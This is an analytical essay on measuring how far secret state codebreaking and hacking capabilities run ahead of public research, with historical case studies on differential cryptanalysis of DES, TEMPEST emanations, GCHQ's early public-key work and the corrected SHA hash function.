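# How far classified state cyber capability has run ahead of public knowledge

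## What a classified lead is and how to measure it

A classified lead is the time by which a government's secret ability to break codes or enter computers is ahead of what researchers outside government know how to do. Governments do not announce such leads, so outsiders reconstruct them afterwards from leaked files, declassified papers, the recollections of retired designers and the hacking tools that security companies find on victims' machines. People usually summarize this evidence by saying that the best agencies are "years ahead", without specifying how many years or what those years measure.

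### Agencies, flaws and tools

Signals-intelligence agencies do much of the secret work. The US National Security Agency (NSA) explains signals intelligence to recruits as information drawn from the electronic signals and systems of foreign targets, including their communications, radars and weapons. The NSA also protects US national security systems and "enables computer network operations", which include hacking. Its British counterpart, the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), described its two missions as signals intelligence and information assurance (GCHQ, 2009). The Intelligence Services Act 1994 lists among GCHQ's functions interfering with equipment that produces electronic emissions and obtaining information from encrypted material.

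The CIA has a hacking arm called the Center for Cyber Intelligence. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* (2024), the centre conducts cyber espionage concerning terrorist organisations and foreign governments. Some of the centre's tools are for "human-enabled operations", which involve a person who can reach the target's network.

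All these agencies rely on software mistakes that give an outsider an opening. Such a mistake is called a flaw, or vulnerability. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to make a system do something its owner did not allow, such as run an intruder's program. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maker, so no repair, or patch, exists. The name refers to the zero days the maker has had to write one. An implant is software or altered hardware that an intruder leaves on a target to keep access or do a task. In a typical operation, an analyst finds the flaw, a developer writes the exploit, and an operator runs it against the target and installs the implant, which may stay in place for years.

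A secret codebreaking method is harder to counter than a software flaw, which matters when measuring a lead. A software maker can remove a flaw with a single patch, often without knowing that anyone was using it. A cipher is a recipe for scrambling messages with a secret key, and an agency's codebreaking method may work against many of them at once. Designers can counter the method only by building new ciphers that resist it, and they can hardly do that on purpose until they know about it.

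An agency that both attacks and defends must choose what to do when it finds a zero-day. It can warn the maker, which protects its own country's machines along with everyone else's, or it can keep the flaw secret and use it, which starts or prolongs a lead. Healey and Daniel (2026) count the US government among the earliest and most prolific users of such capabilities in *After the Flood*, and add that the NSA's own hackers wanted to disclose some flaws because they were so dangerous. The White House published a charter for the decision in 2017. *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, explains that an agency submits any flaw that is both newly discovered and not publicly known, and that the government may then withhold it for operational or intelligence purposes.

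### Why the number of years matters

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research institute RAND, is the best-known attempt to write the lead into a security standard. It sets out what it would take to stop thieves from copying an advanced AI model's weights, the learned numbers that hold its abilities. It sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity". OC1 is roughly one person with some professional expertise, several days and up to $1,000. OC4, the standard operation of a leading state-backed group, is roughly 100 experienced people with a year and up to $10 million. OC5 covers the handful of top-priority operations by the most capable states. These involve about 1,000 people, working for years with up to $1 billion, who have "experience and expertise years ahead of the (public) state of the art".

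RAND gives figures for the staff and the budget but not for the lead, and it has not added one since. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up study on protecting the techniques behind AI models, reprints the OC5 definition, which still says "years" without giving a number.

Other passages in the 2024 report are worded even more loosely. RAND calls for four independent layers of security against OC4 attackers, and eight against OC5. It says that OC4 attackers have many zero-days and other capabilities that "may be years ahead of public knowledge". It also says that states have invented new kinds of attack "years or decades" before others discovered them. These are judgements based on examples RAND collected and interviews with about thirty experts, six of them government specialists in information security. The experts agreed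 much less about what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do than about what less capable attackers can do.

The examples are real, but they measure different things. By RAND's account, the NSA knew a powerful codebreaking method by 1974, well before academics found it in the late 1980s. Chinese hackers used a flaw from the NSA's stock for at least four years before anyone noticed. A weakness in the export version of a police radio cipher, present since 1995, became public in 2023. The first case shows who knew more, the second how long an operation went unseen, and the third how long a weakness lasted, so an average of the three would be meaningless.

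A meaningful estimate of the lead would change decisions. Suppose a company must keep a set of model weights safe for three years. If states lead by two years, public researchers will have found most of today's secret methods, and defenders will have begun to answer them, before the three years are up. If states lead by fifteen, the company will retire the model without learning what it was defending against, so it must plan for some of its defences to fail. The length of the lead matters as much to an agency deciding whether to keep a flaw secret. Where outsiders tend to find the same flaw within months, secrecy gains the agency little and leaves its own country exposed. An estimate would also help readers of published results on AI hacking judge how long a state might already have had the same ability.

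### Four dates and three intervals

Each method, tool or flaw has up to four dates worth recording. The possession date is when the state had the capability. The rediscovery date is when public researchers found the same thing without help from the state. The exposure date is when the public learned that the state's tool existed. The repair date is when the maker fixed the flaw. Many cases lack one or more of these dates. For example, a codebreaking method has no repair date, and an agency may never use a flaw it holds, so there is no operation to expose.

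Subtraction gives three intervals:

- technical lead = rediscovery date − possession date
- exposure delay = exposure date − date of first use
- secret life = date of repair or public disclosure, whichever comes first − date of private discovery

The OC5 definition describes technical lead, since it compares what state experts know with the public state of the art. Exposure delay is the interval most often given in news reports, because a security company that finds an old implant can usually estimate how long it has been running. Secret life is a property of the flaw, so a private broker's zero-day has one just as an agency's does.

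An invented case shows how far apart the three can be. In January 2004 an agency finds a flaw in Quillmail, an imaginary mail server, writes an exploit and installs its first implant. In January 2006 Quillmail's maker rewrites part of the program to make it faster and unknowingly removes the flaw. The implants already in place keep working. In January 2010 a university group studying old mail servers finds the same flaw and publishes a paper on how an attacker could have used it. In January 2020 a security company finds the agency's implant on a retired server and announces the discovery.

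| Interval | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret life | January 2004: the agency finds the flaw | January 2006: the maker removes it | 2 years |
| Technical lead | January 2004: the agency has the flaw and exploit | January 2010: the university group publishes | 6 years |
| Exposure delay | January 2004: the agency installs its first implant | January 2020: the security company announces its find | 16 years |

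Only the six-year figure compares what the agency knew with what the public knew. Many journalists covering the 2020 announcement would report a sixteen-year lead, but that overstates it, because anyone who had read the university paper knew the technique for the last ten of those years. The two-year figure measures how long a fully updated Quillmail server was open to the agency. It understates the agency's lead in skill, because the repair taught outsiders nothing about the technique, and four more years passed before a public researcher understood what had been possible.

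If the university group had instead published in January 2003, a year before the agency's discovery, and the maker had overlooked the paper, the technical lead would be minus one year. The agency would have been behind the public, and the flaw would have had no secret life. The exposure delay would still be sixteen years. A state can keep an operation hidden for many years using published techniques, so a long exposure delay may reflect careful concealment, or victims who never checked, as easily as superior knowledge.

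### What counts as having a capability

Much of the disagreement over particular cases comes down to what it means to say that an agency "had" a capability. It may mean that the agency had the idea, because someone there understood the method or had found the flaw. It may also mean that the agency had a working tool, or that it had used the tool against a real target. An internal memorandum can establish that the agency had the idea, a finished program that it had the tool, and an infected machine that it used the tool.

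For software flaws, the step from idea to tool is usually short. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied a collection of more than 200 zero-days and the exploits written for them, and Defense Daily reported the median time from finding a flaw to a fully working exploit as 22 days. That is negligible against a lead of several years, though half of the exploits took longer. In codebreaking, the step can take years, because a mathematician may see how to attack a cipher long before anyone can afford a machine fast enough to do it.

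Measuring a lead requires recording which kind of possession the evidence supports, such as an idea or a working program, and comparing like with like. If an agency memorandum of 1980 outlines an attack, an academic paper of 1988 outlines the same attack, and a public program of 1995 carries it out, the technical lead from idea to idea is eight years. The gap between the memorandum and the program is fifteen years, but the public took seven of those years to turn its own idea into software, and the agency may have needed just as long. Exposure delay always runs from first use, while secret life runs from private discovery, even if the discoverer waited years to write an exploit.

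### Dating the start

Evidence about when a case began nearly always arrives late, and it nearly always gives only the latest possible date. For example, a compiler, the program that turns a programmer's text into a runnable file, commonly stamps the file with the date on which it did so. If the stamp on a recovered tool reads June 2008, its makers had a working tool by then. They may have had earlier versions for years, and they had the idea before that. A technical lead counted from June 2008 is therefore a minimum.

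The same stamp also sets June 2008 as the earliest possible first use of that copy, since nobody could have run it before it existed. An exposure delay counted from that date is therefore a maximum, unless an earlier version was already in use. Authors can forge a stamp, and a computer's clock can be wrong, so an analyst should look for a second piece of evidence that agrees, such as the age of the operating system the tool was written for.

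Leaked documents also give only a latest possible start date. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, dates the theft of the CIA centre's tool archives to 20 April 2016 and WikiLeaks's first publication from them to 7 March 2017. Every tool in the stolen archive existed in some form by the day of the theft, so counting from publication instead would miss 321 days. But a given tool might have been a week old or five years old when the thief copied it, and the theft date alone doesn't show which. Recollections have the same limit. RAND writes that the NSA was "already well aware" of differential cryptanalysis, the codebreaking method mentioned earlier, by 1974, so the true start could be earlier than that.

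### Dating the end

The end of a technical lead is easier to document than its start. Rediscovery ends the lead only if it is independent and public. A company that works out a secret method and agrees to keep quiet does not end it, because public researchers still do not have the method. A rival state that steals the tool does not end it either. A leak does end the lead in practice, but nobody can then know how long outsiders would have needed to find the method on their own, so the lead should be recorded as a minimum. If an agency had a method in 2005 and a leak revealed it in 2013, before any outsider had found it, the technical lead was at least eight years.

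A tool counts as exposed from its first public description, even if years pass before anyone can name the state behind it. A suspicious file in a security company's collection does not count as exposure until an analyst examines it and publishes. A flaw counts as repaired when the maker issues a fix that works, even if users install it much later. RAND cites the breach of the password company LastPass, which began on an employee's home computer through a flaw that the software's maker had patched more than two years before. The flaw was no longer a zero-day, but the employee had not installed the patch.

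### Recording what nobody knows

A censored case is one whose start or end date is unknown, so that its length is known only as a minimum or a maximum. The term comes from statistics and does not refer to official secrecy. If an agency had a method by 1990 at the latest and public researchers found it in 2000, the technical lead is at least ten years, and the entry should read "≥ 10". If the agency is known to have started in 1990 but 2000 is only the date of the earliest public paper found so far, the lead is at most ten years, "≤ 10", because an older paper may exist. If both dates are only latest possible dates, subtracting them gives no bound. The agency might have started in 1975 and led by 25 years, or started in 1990 and trailed a forgotten paper from 1985. Such a case should be listed with its length marked unknown.

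When the evidence gives only an earliest and a latest possible date for an event, the length of the lead is a range. TEMPEST attacks recover information from the stray signals that electronic equipment gives off. According to RAND, American awareness of them began during the Second World War, and the first unclassified paper on them appeared in 1985. Taking the war as 1939 to 1945, the technical lead in the idea was between 40 and 46 years, provided that the 1985 paper did not draw on secret work.

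Keeping qualifiers such as "at least" matters when averaging leads. For example, three leads might be 3 years, 5 years and "at least 10". Dropping the third gives a mean of 4 years, and treating it as exactly 10 gives 6. The true mean is at least 6, so dropping the third lead always gives too low a figure, and treating it as exact does too if the lead was longer than 10 years. Minimums are common in this subject because evidence about when a capability began often gives only a "no later than" date, and the longest leads are the most likely to be minimums.

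Cases that have never come to light are a different problem, since they have no entry to attach a sign to. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Leaving out such cases makes exposure delays look shorter than they are. An implant that a state first used in 2015 and that a security company finds in 2035 would have a delay of twenty years, but it is missing from every list compiled today. One first used in the same year and exposed in 2018 is on all of those lists, with a delay of three years.

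## Dating a secret method: differential cryptanalysis and the DES cipher

Differential cryptanalysis is a codebreaking method that the NSA knew well by 1974, according to RAND. It works against ciphers built like the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM developed around 1974 and the US government adopted in 1977 for its unclassified data. Banks relied on DES for decades. IBM would not explain the reasons for its design, and critics suspected a hidden weakness. Coppersmith (1994), who had helped design the cipher, explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that IBM had been hiding its knowledge of an attack that DES could resist.

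### How DES scrambles a message

DES encrypts 64 bits at a time with a secret 56-bit key. It splits the 64 bits into two halves and mixes them in sixteen rounds. Each round takes one half, combines it with some of the key bits, passes the result through eight small lookup tables called S-boxes, shuffles the output, and combines that with the other half. Each S-box turns six bits into four.

The combining operation, exclusive-or (XOR), compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Applied to two messages, it shows their difference by putting a 1 wherever they disagree. Shuffling and XOR change differences in a fully predictable way, and a cipher made of nothing else would be easy to break. Only the S-boxes behave irregularly, so the strength of DES depends on how well its designers chose them.

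### How the attack finds the key

Differential cryptanalysis follows the difference between two messages through DES. An attacker following a single message would soon lose track of it, because unknown key bits enter at every S-box in every round. The method requires a way to make the victim's machine encrypt messages the attacker has chosen.

Suppose that two messages have the six-bit pieces 101100 and 011000, which differ by 110100, just before the key bits are applied at an S-box. If those key bits are 010011, the S-box receives 111111 and 001011, which still differ by 110100. Any other key bits would also leave the difference unchanged, because they flip the same positions in both pieces. The attacker therefore knows the difference entering the S-box without knowing anything about the key.

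The output difference is less certain, but it is far from random. There are 32 pairs of six-bit inputs with the difference 110100. As Coppersmith notes, the first S-box produces only eight of the sixteen possible output differences from these pairs, and one of them, 0010, comes from eight pairs, where an even spread would give it two. An attacker who guesses 0010 is therefore right a quarter of the time, instead of one time in sixteen.

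The shuffled output helps determine the difference entering the next round, where the attacker makes further bets. A chain of bets through the cipher is a "probable pattern". Its probability is roughly the product of the bets' probabilities, so it falls steeply with every round. To compensate, the attacker uses an enormous number of message pairs, all with the same starting difference, and picks out those whose enciphered versions differ as the pattern predicts.

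Those pairs reveal key bits in the last round. The enciphered text shows the message bits that went into each S-box, and the pattern supplies the difference that came out. If the input difference is 110100 and the output difference is 0010, only 16 of the 64 possible inputs to the S-box fit (eight pairs of inputs). That leaves 16 candidates for six bits of the key. Another pair with different message bits leaves another 16, and the true value is on both lists. Some pairs fit the pattern by chance and suggest wrong values, but these are scattered, so the right value appears most often. Landau (2000), in *Standing the Test of Time*, explains that the published attack on DES recovers 48 key bits this way and finds the other eight by trying every possibility.

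### How IBM's designers blunted it

An S-box is "active" in a round if the two messages differ in the bits entering it. Identical inputs give identical outputs, so the attacker only has to guess how the outputs will differ at active S-boxes. IBM's team therefore tried to make each guess unlikely to be right and to force the attacker to make many of them.

To reduce an attacker's odds, the team required that for any input difference, no more than eight of the 32 pairs could share an output difference. Each active S-box therefore multiplies the probability of a pattern by at most one quarter. The example of 110100 and 0010 reaches this limit.

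Other rules increased the number of active S-boxes, those whose inputs differ, in any pattern an attacker could use. Changing one input bit of an S-box had to change at least two output bits, and no two output bits of one S-box could feed the same S-box in the next round. Small differences therefore spread, and no pattern can have just one active S-box in every round. Coppersmith uses arguments of this kind to derive an average of at least 1.6 active S-boxes a round, with one exception. The best published version of the attack needs its pattern to hold for only twelve of the sixteen rounds, which at 1.6 a round involves about 19 active S-boxes. Even if each one had the maximum probability of one quarter, the whole pattern would hold only about once in 275 billion tries. Real patterns are less likely still, because few active S-boxes reach that maximum.

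The exception is a repeating pattern in which three neighbouring S-boxes are active in one round and none in the next. It is the attacker's most promising choice, and the team wrote a separate rule to make it as improbable as they could. They reduced its probability to 35/8192, or about 1 in 234, for every two rounds. Over twelve rounds, the probability is that figure to the sixth power, or about 1 in 160 trillion.

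Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, the Israeli cryptographers who made the method famous, used this pattern. They estimated that their attack needed 2^47.2 chosen messages, or about 160 trillion. IBM's team had thus found the pattern that determines how many messages the attack needs and deliberately raised that number, which takes much more than a vague idea of the method.

The attack was never a practical way to read DES traffic because the victim's machine would have to encrypt more than a thousand trillion bytes of text chosen by the attacker. Trying all 2^56 keys takes more operations, about 72,000 trillion, but attackers can run them on their own machines with a single known message. DES was eventually broken this way. Landau describes a machine that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built in 1998 for less than $250,000. It found a key in 56 hours.

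### When the public caught up

Coppersmith writes that IBM's team knew differential cryptanalysis well "as early as 1974" and called it the "T attack". Outsiders reached it in stages, so how long the technical lead lasted depends on which stage counts as rediscovery.

| Public event | Year | Years after 1974 |
|---|---|---|
| Bert den Boer breaks a four-round version of FEAL, a Japanese cipher, by comparing related messages | 1988 | 14 |
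| Shamir demonstrates an attack on an eight-round version of DES but does not explain it | 1989 | 15 |
| Sean Murphy, and then Biham and Shamir, publish the method | 1990 | 16 |
| Biham and Shamir publish an attack on full DES that needs 2^47.2 messages | 1992 | 18 |
| Coppersmith publishes IBM's design rules | 1994 | 20 |

Den Boer's work contained some of the ideas, but nobody could have derived the general method from it. Shamir's demonstration showed other researchers that something was possible, but not how to do it. The method became public in 1990, which is the best end date for comparing secret and public knowledge of the idea. The lead began in 1974 at the latest, so it should be recorded as "≥ 16" years.

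There is a case for dating the public discovery to 1992. In *Adi Shamir and Eli Biham reveal "Differential Cryptanalysis"*, a report posted from the conference where they presented the method, Gilmore (1990) put the work needed to attack full DES at 2^58, more than trying every key. Two years later, Biham and Shamir had found ways to skip the outer rounds and reduce that work. If IBM's team already had those refinements in 1974, its lead in attacking the full cipher was eighteen years. The team certainly knew the central pattern, but Coppersmith credits Biham and Shamir with the rest and does not claim it for IBM.

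People tend to remember the NSA's lead as twenty years. In *The Legacy of DES* (2004), Schneier argued that academics had taken two decades to see that the NSA's changes improved DES, so the agency had been two decades ahead. That interval fits the publication of IBM's rules in 1994, but the method had already been in print for four years by then. Schneier also credits the NSA with knowledge that Coppersmith's paper documents only at IBM.

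The starting date relies on the memory of a participant who wrote twenty years later and warned readers that he had strong opinions about DES, but the S-boxes provide a check. Gilmore reported that almost any change to DES, even reordering its eight S-boxes, made it easier to attack. He inferred within days that the designers had known of this attack or of rules that happened to defeat it. He also drew this inference from the number of rounds, since the 1990 attack was faster than searching all keys at fifteen rounds but not at sixteen. That evidence is weaker because IBM's earlier cipher Lucifer already had sixteen rounds. Even without the recollections, counting from the government's adoption of those S-boxes in 1977 gives a lead of at least 13 years.

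The publication of DES probably shortened the lead. Until then, few people outside government had a serious cipher to study, and DES gave them one whose tables were designed to resist the secret method. Dickie George, an NSA official who had evaluated DES in the 1970s, said in 2011 that it "presented a problem for the world to work on" (Route Fifty, *NSA reveals its secret*, 2011). Biham and Shamir's discovery still counts as independent, because nobody had told them why the tables looked as they did. Even with an example of the defence available to the public, the secret lasted 15 years from the proposal of DES in 1975, or 13 from its adoption.

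### What the NSA knew, and when

Coppersmith writes that IBM, after discussions with the NSA, decided not to publish its design rules because they would reveal a technique useful against many ciphers and weaken an American advantage over other countries. He does not say when the NSA first had the technique.

Levy's *Crypto* (2001), a history based partly on interviews with the IBM team, gives the fullest account. According to Levy, IBM researchers discovered the T attack (their name for differential cryptanalysis) in 1974, found that their own cipher was vulnerable to it and redesigned the S-boxes. News of this alarmed the NSA. Levy infers from the agency's behavior that it "apparently" already knew the method well and had classified it, and that it had "presumably" been using it against foreign ciphers.

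The rules for the meetings made firmer evidence hard to obtain. IBM's staff presented their work while the NSA's staff listened, under orders not to discuss it. The NSA's staff then met separately to decide whether IBM had found anything sensitive. The NSA would have demanded silence if it had recognised one of its own methods, but also if it had just heard a powerful new idea and wanted to keep it from other countries. The strictness of its demands makes the first explanation more likely, but does not show when the NSA first knew of the method.

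Official accounts do not settle the matter either. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) concluded that IBM invented the algorithm and that the NSA "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes. The NSA's internal history, *Cold War III*, describes a closer relationship, in which the agency gave Walter Tuchman, who led IBM's project, a security clearance and worked jointly with him on the cipher. The declassified account of DES does not date the agency's knowledge of the T attack. In 2011, George described a larger role for the NSA, saying "We had to change the S-boxes." If he was right, the agency had its own expertise to apply before the design was final. But the remarks that Route Fifty reported do not name the attack he had in mind, and he said that notes from the NSA's evaluation teams conflicted.

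The NSA entry of "≥ 16" is sound if Levy correctly dates IBM's disclosures to 1974, because the agency had the method from then on, even if it learned it from IBM. If the NSA knew of the method earlier, its lead was longer by an unknown amount. RAND states as fact that the agency was "already well aware" of the method, but Levy offers this only as a deduction.

### A company that kept the secret

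The NSA was at least sixteen years ahead of the published literature on differential cryptanalysis. IBM also knew the method throughout those sixteen years, so the NSA's lead over IBM had ended by 1974.

IBM had commercial reasons to cooperate. It needed export licences to sell the cipher abroad, and it feared embarrassment if someone broke it. The NSA offered to test the algorithm and vouch for it in exchange for control. Tuchman told Levy that his team numbered its documents and locked them in safes at the agency's request. Under a secrecy order on an earlier IBM patent, anyone who talked about it faced a $10,000 fine, two years in prison, or both. IBM stayed silent even after the secrecy had served its purpose, and published its own account only in 1994.

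Outsiders knew there was a secret. At a government workshop in 1977, IBM told critics that the NSA had found sensitive information while testing the cipher and had asked the company to stay silent. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published that explanation in April 1978, twelve years before differential cryptanalysis became public. Many critics still suspected that the NSA had a trapdoor, a weakness planted for its own use, although the information concerned a strength of the cipher.

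IBM's success also suggests that the method was not extraordinarily hard to find. Horst Feistel first showed Lucifer, the cipher he had invented, to his testing colleagues in January 1973, and they had the T attack by the end of 1974. Tuchman recalled that the developers had almost nothing to read on modern cipher design and taught themselves at a blackboard. Since a small corporate group found the attack in under two years, the sixteen-year lead was probably due more to the scarcity of outside cryptographers and IBM's silence than to the difficulty of the mathematics.

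That argument is weaker if IBM had inside help. Feistel had worked on military identification systems for an Air Force laboratory. Konheim, his manager at IBM, suggests in *The Impetus to Creativity in Technology* that Feistel may have seen classified methods of cipher design during that work. Konheim also told Levy he believed the NSA had given Feistel the idea of S-boxes at a summer workshop. Both are guesses about how Feistel learned to build ciphers, and neither traces the T attack to the NSA. Levy credits IBM's researchers with finding that attack unaided.

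### What the designers missed

In 1993 the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui published a different attack on DES, linear cryptanalysis. The attacker uses XOR to add certain bits of the message and its enciphered version. If the total matches a sum of certain key bits noticeably more or less than half the time, enough examples will reveal that sum. Chaining such relations through the rounds yields more of the key.

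The fifth S-box has a striking irregularity of this kind. Its second input bit should equal the XOR of its four output bits for about 32 of the 64 possible inputs, but Landau reports that it does so for only 12. Matsui's attack needs about 2^43 messages, roughly a sixteenth as many as Biham and Shamir's, and the attacker only has to know the messages, not choose them. In 1994, twelve workstations broke a DES-enciphered message this way in fifty days.

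IBM's rules offered some protection. They required that no single output bit of an S-box come too close to a simple sum of input bits, and Coppersmith credits that rule with helping DES resist the attack. But the rule did not cover combinations of output bits, so it did not exclude the irregularity in the fifth S-box. Coppersmith names a stronger rule that would have covered them but says that, as far as he could remember, the team never used it. The team had identified the attacker's best pattern for differential cryptanalysis and made its probability as low as they could, yet they left a large bias of this other kind in a table they had chosen with great care.

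Ignorance explains IBM's failure to protect DES against linear cryptanalysis much better than indifference does. The company was staking its reputation on a cipher it was releasing to the public, and it had already rebuilt the S-boxes to stop another attack unknown to outsiders. Noticing the bias in the S-boxes would not have been enough to reveal the danger, either. *Analysis*, lecture notes from the University of Mainz, dates Shamir's first public report of such biases to 1985, and no one turned them into a systematic attack until Matsui did.

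The NSA is a harder case because it had mixed motives. *NSA, NIST, and post-quantum cryptography* (2022), a post on the cr.yp.to blog, quotes a passage about the DES debate from the agency's internal history. Officials had wondered whether a standard could withstand everything short of a massive search of all keys and still be weak enough for some very expensive attack. An agency with that aim might have noticed the linear weakness and said nothing. But the post argues that the short key already served the purpose. An agency that could build a machine to search 2^56 keys had little need for an attack that required trillions of known messages under one key, and little reason to fix the flaw.

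George's account suggests that the NSA did not know about linear cryptanalysis. He said that the NSA wanted to be sure no attack on DES was better than trying every key, and that he doubted the agency was good enough to hide anything outsiders would not find. But linear cryptanalysis is harder to carry out than a key search, so DES could have met that standard even if the NSA knew about the technique. The NSA's technical lead in linear cryptanalysis is therefore unknown. The agency may have been many years ahead of Matsui, or he may have discovered the technique first.

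## How the codebreaking lead changed between the 1970s and the 2010s

The lead in differential cryptanalysis, which lasted at least sixteen years, began when few people outside government studied ciphers. Other documented leads began between 1943 and 2010. Most of the later ones were much shorter, and in several cases outsiders found mistakes in the agency's own work.

### Stray signals, 1943 to 1985

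The longest documented lead began with an accidental discovery during the Second World War. A researcher at Bell Telephone was testing a machine that enciphered teletype messages for the US Army and Navy. Each time the machine advanced a step, a spike appeared on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory, and he could read the message being enciphered from the spikes. Switches and relays give off small bursts of radio energy as they work, and these bursts travel through the air or along nearby wires and pipes. *TEMPEST*, an internal NSA article, describes the discovery and dates the first spike to 1943. Crypto Museum dates the article to summer 1972 and its partial release to 2007.

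The Army's Signal Corps doubted that anyone could exploit the effect in the field, so Bell's engineers set up about 80 feet from one of its cipher centres, across a street in New York, and recorded for an hour. Three or four hours later they had recovered about 75% of the text. The Signal Corps still rejected Bell's shielded machine as too cumbersome and told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across. After the war the staff dispersed, and the problem was apparently forgotten until the CIA rediscovered it in 1951 on the same type of machine.

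Wim van Eck, an engineer at the Dutch telephone company's laboratory, began work on the problem in January 1983. His 1985 paper, *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units*, showed that a normal television receiver with about $15 of extra parts could reproduce the picture on a distant computer screen. He estimated a range of about a kilometre for a screen in a plastic case. The technical lead in demonstrating the attack was 42 years counting from Bell's discovery in 1943, or 34 years counting from 1951, when American agencies took up the problem for good.

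The lead in knowing about the risk was much shorter. The open literature mentioned electromagnetic radiation as a computer security risk by 1967, at most 24 years after Bell's discovery. Van Eck wrote that defence specialists had known of the problem for over twenty years. Outsiders lacked the protective measures, which were secret, and wrongly assumed that only professionals with very sophisticated equipment could carry out the attack. The Soviet Union may also have known about the risk. According to the NSA's article, in 1954 it published interference limits that were much stricter for teletypewriters than for noisier industrial machines.

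### Public-key encryption, 1970 to 1977

An ordinary cipher requires both parties to share a secret key beforehand. James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that in the 1960s the armed forces had trouble managing all the keys they needed. Like everyone else, he at first assumed that secure communication was impossible without a shared secret. He changed his mind after reading a wartime Bell report about a telephone line on which the recipient adds noise to drown out the speaker. The recipient knows the noise and can subtract it, while an eavesdropper can't. Ellis realised that encryption might work without a shared secret if the recipient took part in it. In January 1970 he proved that this was possible in principle, using lookup tables far too large to build.

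His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method, which he described in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (1973). The receiver chooses two large prime numbers and sends out their product, N. The sender raises the message to the power N, divides by N and transmits the remainder. Anyone who knows the two primes can easily undo this, but working them out from N takes impractically long. With the small primes 5 and 7, for example, N is 35 and the message 2 becomes 18. The RSA method, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described in 1977, is nearly the same, except that the receiver also chooses the power.

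A third GCHQ employee, Malcolm Williamson, devised a way for two parties to agree on a key in public. *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974) described an early version that took three transmissions. In his later, simpler version, each party raises the same public number to a secret power and sends the result to the other. Each then raises the number they received to their own secret power. Both end up with the same number, which an eavesdropper cannot feasibly compute. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two researchers outside government, published almost exactly this method in November 1976.

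| Result | GCHQ document | Public document | Technical lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret is possible | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| Encryption based on multiplying primes | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Simple key exchange | August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months to nearly 3 years |
| Encryption based on the "knapsack" problem | None | October 1977 | None |

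The third lead is a range because, according to Ellis, Williamson wrote up the simple version long after he thought of it. Nobody at GCHQ had anticipated the knapsack method, a public invention that proved weak.

GCHQ did not reveal the work until 1997, so a journalist counting from Ellis's proof could have reported a 27-year lead. But for most of that time the secret was only who had been first. Official retrospectives can also be wrong about who was first. NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* credits Ellis with the scheme based on primes, but Ellis himself credits it to Cocks.

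The insiders underestimated their competitors. In *Non-Secret Encryption*, a history written for the NSA, Bomgardner reports that Ellis wrote in July 1976 that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to put their concept into practice. They had a working method about a month later. On 15 October, Andrew Arenth, an NSA official, recorded that non-secret encryption was no longer a secret.

In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Schneier (1998) argues that GCHQ found the mathematics without understanding its significance. He writes that the British did not see it as a solution to key management, a claim that is hard to reconcile with Ellis's account of where the idea came from. His point about digital signatures, which let anyone check who wrote a message, is better supported, since Ellis's history does not claim them for GCHQ. Schneier notes that the first military device to use public-key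 encryption, a secure telephone called the STU-III, appeared only in the 1980s. GCHQ therefore led in ideas, but there is no sign that it had a comparable lead in working equipment.

IBM's team found differential cryptanalysis within about a year of Cocks's discovery, but the technique stayed out of public view for more than four times as long, probably because few people outside government had a reason to develop general attacks on ciphers. Diffie and Hellman, by contrast, wanted to distribute keys on computer networks with many users, a problem that civilians had too.

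### What the agency wrote in 1989

Some NSA staff expected their advantage to shrink. Bomgardner quotes Robert Kibler, an agency mathematician, who warned in an internal journal in 1979 that it "will certainly be eroded" as others discovered and spread ideas. *Third Party Nations*, a 1989 article in the agency's classified quarterly, presents the debate over sharing codebreaking technology with partner countries as a dialogue between a "Liberal", who favours sharing, and a "Conservative", who opposes it.

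The Liberal points out that public literature on advanced techniques is multiplying and that anyone can buy good encryption equipment cheaply. The Conservative agrees that knowledge will spread but replies that the gap between public technology and its actual use is "ordinarily very wide". A partner country may not have built something that it could build in theory. American help would narrow that gap and make the partner's messages harder to read.

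After the article was declassified, the academic cryptographer Matt Blaze read it and concluded, in *How far is the NSA ahead of the public crypto community?* (2008), that even the cautious side relied more on outsiders' failure to deploy what they knew than on better mathematics. That side seemed to think its mathematical advantage was shrinking. Another passage supports Blaze's conclusion, since the Conservative attributes many intelligence successes more to the breadth of the collection effort than to advanced skill.

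But the article as a whole does not fully support Blaze's reading. Two pages after the remark about deployment, the Conservative calls cryptology a field in which the United States "still holds a substantial lead". The dialogue is also about foreign governments, so it provides little direct evidence about universities. The author endorsed neither speaker and expected readers to keep the views they already held.

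### Mistakes in the agency's own designs

In the 1990s the NSA designed cryptography for public use, which gave outsiders a chance to test its work. One design was the Secure Hash Algorithm (SHA), which the US government published in 1993. A hash function condenses a file of any size into a short fingerprint. It is secure only if nobody can find a collision, meaning two files with the same fingerprint. An attacker who found one could swap one file for the other.

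In 1995, at the NSA's urging, the government issued a corrected version of SHA. The only change was an added one-bit rotation in the way the algorithm expands the message, and the agency did not explain what flaw this fixed. Three years later the French cryptographers Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux published an attack on the original version that needed about 2^61 steps to find a collision, compared with 2^80 for brute force. The attack did not work against the corrected version, so they had very probably found the flaw that the NSA had fixed.

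That gives the NSA a technical lead of at least three years. The lead was also probably at most five years, and such an upper limit is rare for a secret method. If the agency had known of the flaw in 1993, it probably would not have released the algorithm for the government's own use and then corrected it in public. This suggests it learned of the flaw after publication.

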